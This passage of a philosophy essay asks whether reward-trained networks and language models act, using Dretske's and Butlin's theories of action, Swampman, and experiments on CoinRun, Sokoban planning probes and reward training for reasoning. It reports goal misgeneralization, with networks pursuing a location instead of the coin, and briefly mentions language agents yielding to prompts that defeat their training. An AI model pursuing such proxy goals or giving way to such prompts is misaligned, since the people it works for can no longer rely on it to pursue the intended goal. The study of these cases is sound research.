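Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The incentive to pursue the coin was tiny. If a network that ignores the coin still hits it half the time when it is out of place, it loses an average of 5 of the 10 possible points in those levels, or 0.1 points per level across all of training.

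Shah and colleagues varied the distance instead. When the coin could be anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level during training, the networks learned to get it wherever it was in the test. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within an area in one corner of a maze, the network kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the task.

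These experiments are good evidence for Dretske's view that reward works as a structuring cause. The same test level, with the coin in the same place, leads to different behavior depending on where coins were placed in training. The experiments also show that the network's problem differs from the bird's. The bird has no state that distinguishes a monarch from a viceroy, so eating more viceroys would only weaken its avoidance of both. The network could detect the coin all along, and it began to use that information once doing so affected its reward.

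Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by asking a person. Their proprietary method produced two candidate goals that fit the original training: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between two pictures illustrating these goals, and after further training the network got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. That is an improvement, but the person's opinion about what mattered became part of the explanation, as the engineer's does for the thermostat.

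### Reading a plan inside a network

Moving the coin shows what guides a network's moves but not which internal states guide them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for these states in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

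The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network seems to store information about what it is going to do. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

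The paths also improved with time. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five steps of a game, the probes' predictions grew more accurate over the extra rounds of computation. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box. A few rounds later, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked.

To test whether these plans control the network's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's internal numbers so that squares on the short route looked like squares it would never use, and the start of the long route looked like part of its plan. They counted a change as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of a similar size in random directions.

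| Layer changed | Long walking route: probe's directions | Long walking route: random directions | Long route for a box: probe's directions | Long route for a box: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between attempts, so the gap for boxes in the first layer is not very impressive. But the gaps in the third layer are hard to explain unless the network uses these states to choose its moves.

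This matters for the view that systems act for reasons when they search ahead with a model of their surroundings. The Sokoban network is model-free, since its designers gave it no model or search procedure, but it seems to have learned to plan anyway. We can't tell from the name of a system's training method whether it looks ahead. The result also helps with the case of the man who buys a bottle opener on Thursday, for which Dretske needed reinforcement to produce a general ability to combine steps into new plans. Reinforcement apparently did that here, although the designers helped by giving the network a layout that matched the board. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a more general network could learn to plan in a more general environment.

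### Which conditions the tests can confirm

Probes are good evidence that a network has states that correlate with something, as Dretske's account requires. In Sokoban, however, the states correlate with the network's own future moves and the resulting pushes, which they also help cause. They are more like intentions than like the rat's state, which indicates a lamp that is on regardless of what the rat does. If the network never makes a move it had planned, it has changed its plan or failed to carry it out, but its state wasn't false in the way that the bird's belief about a viceroy might be.

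There is reasonable evidence of learning as well. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more extra puzzles that copy solved when it had time to think first. The plans and the ability to use them seem to have developed together.

None of this tests whether the network learned to use these states *because* of what they correlated with. Changing a state in a finished network shows what the state does now, which is a fact about triggering causes. If engineers had built the same network by setting each connection strength by hand, it would respond in the same way.

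To test the remaining condition, researchers would have to change the network's history. They could retrain the Sokoban network while repeatedly scrambling the states that match its future pushes, so that they no longer match, much as we imagined crossing the rat's nerves. If the network then came to rely on other states, that would be good evidence that the correlation had mattered. This experiment wouldn't solve the butterfly problem, though. Suppose networks trained with coins but no end walls, and networks trained with end walls but no coins, both learned to rely on the same state. If another network had always met coins and end walls together, we couldn't tell from its history which of them the state represents.

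## Swampman, copied networks and imitators: whether the history matters

If engineers set a network's connections by hand to match those of a network that had learned from rewards, the two would respond identically. But on Dretske's theory of action, only the one that learned can act. Two systems could therefore be alike in every present respect and still differ in whether anything they do is an action. Philosophers usually debate this consequence using a human example.

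In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, seems to recognize Davidson's friends and greets them in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place", and that it means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts. He thought Swampman could acquire a mind in time, by building up a history of dealings with the things it seemed to be talking about.

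Dretske accepted this verdict. His theory of action implies that Swampman isn't acting when he walks to the refrigerator on his first evening, because none of his internal states gained control of his legs through learning.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) distinguishes Swampman's missing history of learning, which concerned Davidson, from his missing evolutionary history, which concerns her. A newborn baby lacks only a history of learning. Millikan can therefore say that a baby's crying has a function and that the same noise from a swamp baby would have none, whereas Dretske's theory implies that neither baby acts.

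### Why anyone accepts the verdict

In *Why is Swampman not a zombie?*, Zheng discusses Dretske's use of Swampman in a 2001 work and separates the question of whether the mind is essentially normative from the question of whether it essentially has a history. One argument leads from normativity to history. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false belief has gone wrong. A physical description of a brain covers how things are but not how they are supposed to be, so something else has to supply the standard, and learning and natural selection seem able to do so.

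Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of his Toyota Tercel. Suppose the fuel needle in both cars points to empty when the tank is full. The gauge in Dretske's car is broken, because its makers meant it to show the fuel level. Nobody meant the needle in the copy to show anything, so it is hard to say what it has failed to do.

The argument is more persuasive for the car than for Swampman. If Swampman opens the refrigerator, finds no beer and looks puzzled, it seems obvious that he made a mistake. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls people who share this reaction "Swampman intuitionists". Ludwig's thought experiment about someone who has existed for only five minutes relies on the same reaction, since we would still cite reasons to explain what this person did.

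David Papineau has replied that historical theories of content resemble the discovery that water is H₂O. If a liquid looked and tasted like water but had a different chemistry, some people would want to call it water, and chemists would be right to ignore them. But chemists have this authority because water's composition explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. Historical theories would have the same authority only if Swampman's missing past explained some difference between his behavior and Davidson's, and there is no such difference.

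Sunburn is a better comparison for Dretske. A chance duplicate of sunburned skin would be red and sore, and the same lotion would soothe it, but it wouldn't be sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it. We readily accept this, so some legitimate classifications depend on the past, though others, such as "sore", don't. The two sides disagree about whether "action" depends on the past. Swampman's defenders can point out that we usually decide whether someone acted without asking where their abilities came from.

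### What the present leaves for the past to explain

The argument against history can also be put in terms of probability. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second makes no difference to what we should expect. Swampman's present brain state screens off his past in this sense:

P(movement | present state, past) = P(movement | present state).

Dretske granted this in a 1990 passage that Lalor (1997) quotes in *It Is What You Think*. He replied, as he did about the walk to the refrigerator, that meaning helps to explain why a type of event causes a type of movement, not why one particular event caused another.

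This reply accounts for what Swampman will do, but not for why he is wired to do it. The wiring that takes him to the refrigerator is part of his present state, so we can predict his movements from it as well as we could predict Davidson's from his. Explaining why the wiring exists requires its history, which includes years of looking for things where he remembered leaving them in Davidson's case, and a lightning bolt and a coincidence in Swampman's. Dretske's structuring question therefore has a different answer for each man, even though both would do the same things next.

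Lalor thinks that Dretske gave up too much by defending meaning only for general patterns. On his view, the causal powers of a thought depend partly on how a person's skills connect him to his surroundings. He describes a man who wants briquettes for his grill but does not know what they are made of. The man finds a dealer in the phone book who knows what briquettes are, so his desire leads him to the right thing. Swampman could use the same phone book and rely on the same dealer. If these present connections are what matter, Swampman seems to have them from the start. The philosopher Jerry Fodor likewise held that Swampman means water by "water", because water is what would cause him to use the word in the situations closest to his own.

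Lalor also discusses Colin Allen's argument about counterfeit money. A forged $20 bill buys as much as a real one, but it doesn't follow that forged bills would work if no bill were real. A forgery passes only because the police keep most forgeries out of circulation. Similarly, even if one brain state could have its usual effects without its content, perhaps not all brain states could. The argument works for money because somebody checks whether bills are genuine. But nothing checks whether Swampman's brain states have the right past, so a whole town of swamp people would presumably get along just as he does.

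### How a duplicate would acquire a history

Davidson said that Swampman needed time, and the rat in the Skinner box gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose lightning produces a duplicate of the trained rat. The state that normally indicates the light has a weight of 0.85, and the duplicate presses the lever as soon as the lamp comes on. Under the rule used for the rat's four trials, each rewarded press in the light multiplies the old weight by 0.8 and adds 0.2.

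| Rewarded presses by the duplicate | Weight | Part left over from the lightning | Part from its own presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

(The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.) If food had stopped coming when the duplicate appeared, the weight would have fallen to 0.09 after ten presses, so the duplicate's own experience is keeping the weight up. After three presses its own history accounts for more than half of the connection, and after ten for nearly all of it. On Dretske's theory, the rat has gone from not acting to acting almost fully, though an observer would have seen it press the lever in much the same way every time.

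*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a middle position, on which content depends on structures whose *continued* presence has the kind of cause that confers functions. A structure that arose by accident could apparently meet this requirement if it now persists because of what it does. Swampman would therefore lack thoughts at first, but perhaps not for long. This makes the verdict easier to accept, although it is still odd that he would begin to act at some point without noticing any change.

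Butlin accepts the verdict on Swampman too. He considers the need for a fairly long history a potentially troubling implication of his view, but a correct one. For him the verdict has practical consequences, because engineers routinely make systems whose past differs from what their present behavior suggests.

### Networks that have stopped learning

Engineers often train a network with rewards until it performs well enough, then freeze it, so that it keeps working but its connections no longer change. The CoinRun network that ran past the coin was frozen when researchers tested it.

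Butlin considers two ways of classifying such a network. If an agent is anything that can learn in the right way, the network is already an agent before training, when it moves at random, and stops being one when it is frozen. If an agent is instead anything that performs actions, and actions are outputs with the right kind of cause, the untrained network isn't an agent but the frozen one is. Butlin prefers the second approach. He argues that agents are interesting because they perform actions, and that we need an account of action anyway, since some of an agent's outputs aren't actions.

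If engineers freeze the system in the two-room game once it favors the door, and somebody later empties the chest, it will keep going through the door in every game. The system that was still learning switched to the coin after two wasted trips. On Butlin's view the frozen system's moves are still actions, because it makes them as a result of learning what they lead to. This seems right, because we would say the same of a person. If a brain injury left someone unable to form new lasting memories, we would still count his going to the kitchen for a drink as an action. The comparison isn't perfect, since he can notice that the refrigerator is empty and go to the store, whereas nothing that happens in the game will change the frozen system's route.

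### Networks that imitate

Suppose the engineers record the frozen system's moves and train a new network on them as labeled examples, as AlexNet was trained on labeled pictures. In the first room the correct answer is "door", and in the second it is "chest". After enough examples, this imitator makes the same moves as the original, although it has never earned a point.

The imitator meets Dretske's conditions. It has a state that correlates with being in the first room, and it learned to answer "door" in that state partly because of the correlation. Its moves are also, in a sense, useful for getting the reward, since that is why the original made them. Butlin points out that neither Dretske's conditions nor usefulness alone can distinguish the two networks. Only the original's learning was sensitive to what its outputs led to, so on his instrumental view only the original acts.

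If the coin had been worth 10 and the chest 2, the original would have learned to take the coin. The imitator would still have learned to go through the door from the same records. It would have learned to take the coin only if the engineers had also retrained the original with the new rewards and recorded its new moves. Reward affects the imitator only through the examples, much as temperature affected the thermostat's wiring only through the engineer.

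One objection is that people often learn by imitation. An apprentice cook may salt the water because the chef does, without knowing what the salt is for, and he is surely acting. Butlin can answer that the apprentice, unlike the imitating network, has wider purposes, such as keeping his job, and has learned from experience that copying the chef serves them. But then whether salting the water counts as an action depends on the rest of the apprentice's life, so we can't judge an imitator only by how it learned one task.

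### Copied files

A trained network is essentially a file of numbers. Engineers can copy the file to another computer, and the copy will play the game exactly as the original does. But nobody trained the copy, so no reward ever changed its connections. Does it inherit the original's history?

Neither Butlin nor the other writers discussed here settle whether a network's training counts as learning history for its copies. Butlin says his claims concern particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. If each running copy is a separate implementation, it seems to need its own learning history. But his view requires only that an agent's outputs result from a process that includes the right kind of learning, and a copy's outputs do result from the original's training.

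The copy has a stronger claim to the original's history than Swampman has to Davidson's. If Davidson had learned French instead of English, the lightning would still have produced an English speaker, since the likeness was a coincidence, whereas if the original network had learned to take the coin, the copy would take it too. Engineers also often save a network during training and load it onto other machines, and Bush and colleagues ran some of their Sokoban tests on saved copies. If loading a file erased a network's history, hardly any network in use would count as acting.

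Dretske's treatment of the scarlet gilia, however, points the other way. He excluded its color change because the states whose indicating mattered were in the plant's ancestors, not in the plant itself. A copied network seems to be related to the original as an offspring is to its parent. Whether the training history is the copy's own depends on what we count as the same individual. If a network is a pattern of connections that can exist in many places, every copy has been through the training, but if it is one particular running system, no later copy has.

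Imitation makes the problem harder. If the original's training counts as part of the copy's history, one could ask why it doesn't also count as part of the imitator's, since the original's rewards shaped both. The best answer is that copying a file preserves the connections that rewards strengthened, whereas an imitator receives only the original's moves and forms its own connections by learning to match them. This fits Dretske's idea that learning gives control to particular internal states. But engineers could easily copy half of a network and train the other half by imitation, and the distinction would then be less clear.

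### Asking what a system would do

These puzzles arise because Dretske's and Butlin's accounts depend on a system's history. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 25 percent of the time, choosing left gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that finds out about the change and switches to left is an agent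 in this sense. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The test requires a change in the ice that lasts long enough for the mouse to learn from it. If the ice changes for only one trial after the mouse has settled on a habit, its failure to switch is uninformative. The method can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If researchers arrange that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice. Its interest in the cheese, by contrast, doesn't depend on the cheese leading to anything further. Researchers can therefore identify a goal without knowing how the animal acquired it, which Dretske's account of desire doesn't allow.

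Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a reward-trained network's policy generally won't adapt once it is frozen, so it isn't an agent alone, but the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them.

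This is closer to Dretske's view than it looks, since both trace the purpose of a simple system back to whatever shaped it. But Dretske asks what the shaping process did, while Kenton and colleagues ask what it would have done in other circumstances. Including the process that created the thermostat also includes an engineer, who was already an agent, so it is unsurprising that the combination passes. Including a training program is more interesting, because it can adapt a network to a new game without anyone working out the best moves.

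Of the cases in the table, Kenton and colleagues discuss only the thermostat and the frozen network. The other verdicts in the last two columns come from applying their definition.

| System | Acts, on Dretske's conditions? | Acts, on the instrumental view? | Would adapt, taken alone? | Would adapt, counting what made it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes, with its designers |
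| Swampman on his first day | No | No | Yes | Yes, but the lightning adds nothing |
| Reward-trained network, still learning | Yes | Yes, increasingly | Yes | Yes |
| The same network, frozen | Yes | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Frozen imitator | Yes | No | Generally no | Only if we include the original's training |
| Copied file of the frozen network | Unsettled | Unsettled | Generally no | Yes, if we include the original's training |

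Swampman and the frozen network get opposite verdicts in the second and fourth columns. Swampman has no past but would change his route if he learned that the refrigerator was empty, while the network has the right past but cannot change its policy. Most people would probably be surer that Swampman acts than that the frozen network does. If so, our ordinary idea of action depends more on present flexibility than Dretske allowed.

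### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, would say that none of these entries is correct until somebody chooses a frame of reference. They take a system to be an agent only if it has a boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on an earlier choice, and a frame is the set of these choices.

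A frozen network's policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts. But it gives the same output whenever the same input returns, so it isn't adaptive if only a change in the policy counts. The answer also depends on where we draw the boundary, which is the only difference between the last two columns of the table. Abel and colleagues note that the method in *Discovering Agents* likewise depends on which variables a researcher puts in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues show this in that paper with an actor and a critic like those in the CoinRun network. Their method finds two agents with different goals in a detailed model of the system, but only one in a coarser model.

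Goals are the hardest part. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out these descriptions requires some principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary. That seems too strong, because having to choose a frame doesn't make every frame equally good. If we describe the rock as having a goal, we can't predict anything about it that we couldn't already predict from gravity. They leave open how to choose among frames, but mention usefulness for prediction and explanation as one possible guide.

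Dretske could say that history is a better guide. Nobody chooses which outputs brought a network its rewards, so its training record gives an observer a reason to say that it was pursuing points rather than, for example, the end of the game. The CoinRun experiments show that the record can fit several goals, but it rules out many more. Abel and colleagues could reply that letting the training record settle the matter is itself a choice of frame. Someone who thinks that Swampman acts has chosen a different frame, and the training record can't show that they are wrong.

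## Language models trained with rewards

Most language models in use are trained in at least two stages, and only the later stage uses rewards. If, as Dretske thought, an output is an action because of what set up the link that produces it, we have to ask which stage set up that link.

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text from websites, books and other sources. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine." It continues a text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

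### Predicting the next word

In 2022 Butlin concluded that a model trained only to predict the next word doesn't act, for the same reason that AlexNet doesn't. Training compares each prediction with the word that came next and corrects the weights, so the feedback gives the right answer. The prediction also has no effect on what the model reads next, because the text is already written. The model therefore can't learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later.

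Dretske's own conditions are easier to meet. A good model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity makes it worse at matching verbs to subjects. So the model has a state that correlates with a plural subject and helps control the verb, presumably because plural verbs follow plural subjects in the text it learned from. On Dretske's conditions, writing "are" would be an action, which is no more plausible than saying that AlexNet acts when it labels a panda.

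When people use a model, each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Butlin thinks this makes base models look more like agents than they are. Someone who writes "firstly" is usually preparing for "secondly", but a base model writes it because people do in texts of that kind. Its training never favored the word for making a good ending easier to reach. In this way, it resembles the imitator that learned from another network's records to go through the door. Butlin allows that a base model might learn to look ahead at which words could follow, but says this wouldn't be agency if it served only to predict the next word better.

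Butlin can accept that a base model solves mathematical problems and deny only that it learned to write one word for the sake of another. His argument doesn't depend on a weaker one with which it is easily confused. Some people infer that because a model learned by predicting words, it does nothing but predict words and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

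### Ratings, checkable answers and tools

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on examples of good replies, which is still imitation, and then training it to favor the kinds of replies that people rank higher among its own. Butlin's 2022 example was InstructGPT, which began as the base model GPT-3 and then learned by reinforcement from people's judgments of its replies. The reward depends on the raters' beliefs. If they mistake fluent falsehoods for truths, the model learns to produce fluent falsehoods. But like AlexNet's labelers, the raters have no opinion about which internal states should produce the outputs.

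In a later method, a program sets the reward, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward is 1 if the model's final answer to a mathematical problem matches the known solution, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. They credit this method with the progress of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek also showed that the method works directly on a base model, without first training it on examples of good replies.

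Whether such training makes a model an agent on the instrumental view depends on what we count as an output. If the output is the whole reply, training is a bandit problem, because the model's answer to one question doesn't affect which question comes next. If each word is an output, training is more like the game with two rooms. Writing "First, count the girls" brings no reward itself, but it changes the text the model has to continue and can make a correct ending more likely. The usual algorithms raise the probability of every word in a rewarded reply, which is closer to Monte Carlo control than to Q-learning. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. Treating each word as an output seems right, because the model produces its reply in pieces and each piece becomes part of its next input.

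Butlin has since discussed these systems in *The agency in language agents*. Its abstract on PhilPeople raises the worry that they may not be agents, since they select outputs by querying language models. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report that he counts chatbots tuned on human ratings as agents. Their training makes them sensitive to instrumental value within a reply, but not across a conversation, because each prompt is a separate training problem.

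In 2025 Yue and colleagues complained that training of this kind involved only one exchange with the checking program, and they recommended training over many turns. Developers now also train models on longer tasks that remove this limitation, in which a model might run a program, read the error message and correct a line. The error message comes from outside the model and depends on what the model wrote, so we can agree that outputs affect later inputs without first settling what counts as an output.

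### How much rewards change

Yue and colleagues tested whether reward training teaches a model to solve problems that its base model couldn't. They let each model try each problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded, because a model that can solve a problem may still fail on most tries. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of its tries at a problem has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

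The table shows the percentage of problems solved by one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 others.

| Steps of reward training | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
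| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reward training nearly tripled the share of new problems the model solved on its first try, but slightly reduced the share it solved within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school math competition. The base model solved 23 of them at least once, and a reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses weaken this evidence, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the models gave up to 1,024 replies to each problem. That many random guesses would include the right answer at least once 64 percent of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems.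 The base model had at least one sound solution in five of six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six. Results were similar on programming problems, where tests make lucky guesses very unlikely.

Their claim that base models always do better given enough tries is too strong. In their own results on a set of easier problems, the model solved 96.2 percent within 256 tries before reward training, and between 96.4 and 97.4 percent after 150 training steps, depending on which of six algorithms was used. The results do show that training changed success on the first try far more than it changed what the model could solve given many tries.

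### Old parts and new skills

Other researchers have found cases in which the base model seems unable to solve a problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model solved none of a family of puzzles with 128 tries each, but solved all of them after reward training in stages. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that reward training led to successes on problems with images that the base model fails however often it tries. By contrast, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that across its benchmarks, models lose the ability to solve more problems than they gain, even while they improve at the first try. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved.

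The dispute may be partly about what counts as new. Suppose a puzzle takes five steps and a model gets each step right 20 percent of the time. It will solve the puzzle about once in 3,000 tries, so 128 tries will probably show no success. If training on easier puzzles raises its success on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the hard puzzle 59 percent of the time. Training has only strengthened skills the model already had, but the model can now regularly solve a puzzle it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that reward training improves small skills and thereby builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

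Dretske's argument requires only that learning strengthen a behavior the learner could already produce. The rat and the sea slug are both examples of recruitment, even though each could make the relevant movement before training. Yue and colleagues were worried to find that the base model could already produce the rewarded replies, but this therefore doesn't count against treating those replies as actions.

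Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which one model learns from long solutions written by a stronger model. The student solved more problems than its base model, however many tries they were given, so distillation seems better than reward training at giving a model new abilities, at least on the problems in this study. But it is a form of imitation, and on the instrumental view a student that learned only this way wouldn't be acting when it used those abilities.

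### Which training is behind an answer

*Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk by Sripada, shows a model working out how many sisters Martin has, given that his sister Julia has two sisters and one brother. The model counts the girls first and then answers "three", where a hasty reader might say "two".

Suppose that before reward training the model counts first in 10 percent of its replies and is right in 80 percent of those. The other 90 percent are immediate answers, of which 30 percent are right. In a simplified form of reward training, the developers keep only the correct replies and train the model to count first as often as those replies do. In the first round, correct replies that count first make up 8 percent of all replies and correct immediate answers make up 27 percent, so after training the model counts first 23 percent of the time. After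 five rounds it does so 94 percent of the time.

Reward training mostly explains why the model counted the girls instead of answering immediately. If the checking program had rewarded only very short replies, the same base model would have learned to answer immediately. Prediction training explains why the model wrote a sensible count instead of a string of nonsense. If its training text had contained no worked solutions, the rate of counting might have started at 0 percent, and no number of rounds of reward training would have raised it. Both kinds of training are therefore structuring causes of the same reply, but each explains a different contrast.

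Prediction training already makes a base model tend to count when the question calls for counting, whereas an untrained rat's presses have nothing to do with the lamp. Rewards then make the model count more often, from a rate that was already higher for puzzles than for greetings. On Dretske's conditions, the earlier tendency makes no difference, since both stages involve learning from a correlation. On the instrumental view, only the increase has the right history, as with the part of the slug's gill withdrawal that learning added. Dividing behavior this way seems less odd for speech than for a sea slug. People choose what to say but usually don't choose their accent, and a model's strategy and grammar may differ in roughly the same way.

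Engineers who have kept the base model can estimate how much rewards contributed to a reply. They can give the base model and the reward-trained model the same question and compare the probabilities the two models assign to that reply. Yue and colleagues did something similar with two AIME problems and found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the reward-trained model's replies. The comparison measures how much training changed the probability of a reply, but it doesn't show which internal states the rewards recruited.

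### An instruction in a conversation

A user can also change what a model does without changing any weights. Suppose she writes, "Whenever I send a number, reply with its double," then sends "7", and the model replies "14". The "7" looks like the triggering cause of this reply. The instruction looks like a structuring cause, since the instruction explains why "7" led to "14" and not to a remark about prime numbers. We can vary each while holding the other fixed. With the same instruction, "8" produces "16". If the instruction had asked for triple the number, "7" would have produced "21".

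But the model has no record of the instruction apart from the text of the conversation, which it processes again each time it replies. One could therefore say that the whole conversation triggers the reply and that only training is a structuring cause. The right description depends on what we count as the system. If the system is only the network's weights, the instruction is part of the input, but if it also includes the conversation so far, the instruction has changed the system. The same question arises for a thermostat's dial, because turning it changes which temperatures will light the furnace without changing the wiring.

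On either description, the instruction alone doesn't make "14" an action on Dretske's account. The user set up the link because of her own beliefs and wishes, much as the electrician did. Training gives a better reason to count the reply as an action. If raters rewarded replies that did what people had asked, then the model's states that indicate a user's request gained control over its replies because of what they indicate. The model may never have been asked to double numbers before, but it has learned to follow requests, just as a child who has learned to rely on her memory will follow a memory she has never acted on before.

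A model can also do something more like learning within a conversation. Suppose a model playing the two-room game reads in its transcript that the chest was empty last time, and so takes the coin. Its weights are fixed, like those of the frozen network that kept going through the door, but it has adapted to the consequences of its own earlier move. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin thinks that a chatbot with no reward training is a borderline case, and that whether it is an agent depends on whether it learns systematically enough within a conversation.

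Butlin is more confident that systems are agents when they store what happens to them. In one experiment, 25 simulated characters lived in a virtual town. At each step, software gave a language model a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, used it to generate the character's next action, and recorded the result. A character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited others and collected their suggestions. Butlin counts such characters as agents, and he has no doubt that a program called Reflexion is one, since it evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones. This extends his earlier view considerably, because the learning now takes place in stored text. That seems reasonable if the text is part of the system, but not if the system is only the model's weights, since those have not learned anything.

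### Philosophers who accept and deny it

Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems are agents without asking whether or how artificial agency is possible. In one of the fuller defenses of artificial agency, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that language agents, which are language models with added memory and ways of acting, plausibly have beliefs and desires on most leading theories of mind. They add that a thing has no mental states if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behavior explain everything it does. This condition rules out marionettes and, for nearly the reason that Dretske gave, seems to rule out thermostats too. It does not rule out language agents, because no designer has beliefs about each of their particular outputs.

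Butlin agrees that many language agents act but doubts that they have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, although he sees nothing good in doing so. The state moves him but doesn't seem to give him a reason. Butlin thinks desires must also guide practical reasoning and come from processes that tend to make a creature's desires fit together. The characters in the virtual town fail the second requirement because their designers gave them fixed goals. Butlin's account is stricter than Dretske's, on which receptivity to food is enough for a rat to want it.

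One experiment supports caution about attributing desires to language models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, describes models that report consistent preferences between outcomes, such as how many lives to save. The quality of their work changed when the prompt urged effort, assigned a role or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when good work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. Their stated preferences therefore seem not to control their work, though instructions do. People also fail to work harder for things they say they care about, so the result shows a gap between stated preferences and behavior but doesn't show that models want nothing.

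Others reject the comparison with ordinary agents. *Transforming Agency* (2024) has a section headed "LLMs are not (autonomous) agents" and describes the models as language automata. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents only appear to sustain coherent goals, because they inherit the faults of the models inside them, such as inventing facts and yielding to prompts designed to defeat their training. These faults matter a great deal to anyone who relies on such a system, but they count less against minimal agency, since an animal with erratic habits still acts. If a system's goal changes with small changes in wording, however, explaining its outputs by that goal will often fail, and the instrumental view becomes much less useful for that system.

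### Responsibility for a reward

If a reward-trained model does act, we can ask whether it deserves praise or blame. Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly responsible for what it does. Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. If the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement when it learns. Sripada concludes that an agent whose reward function favors bad outcomes isn't responsible for pursuing them.

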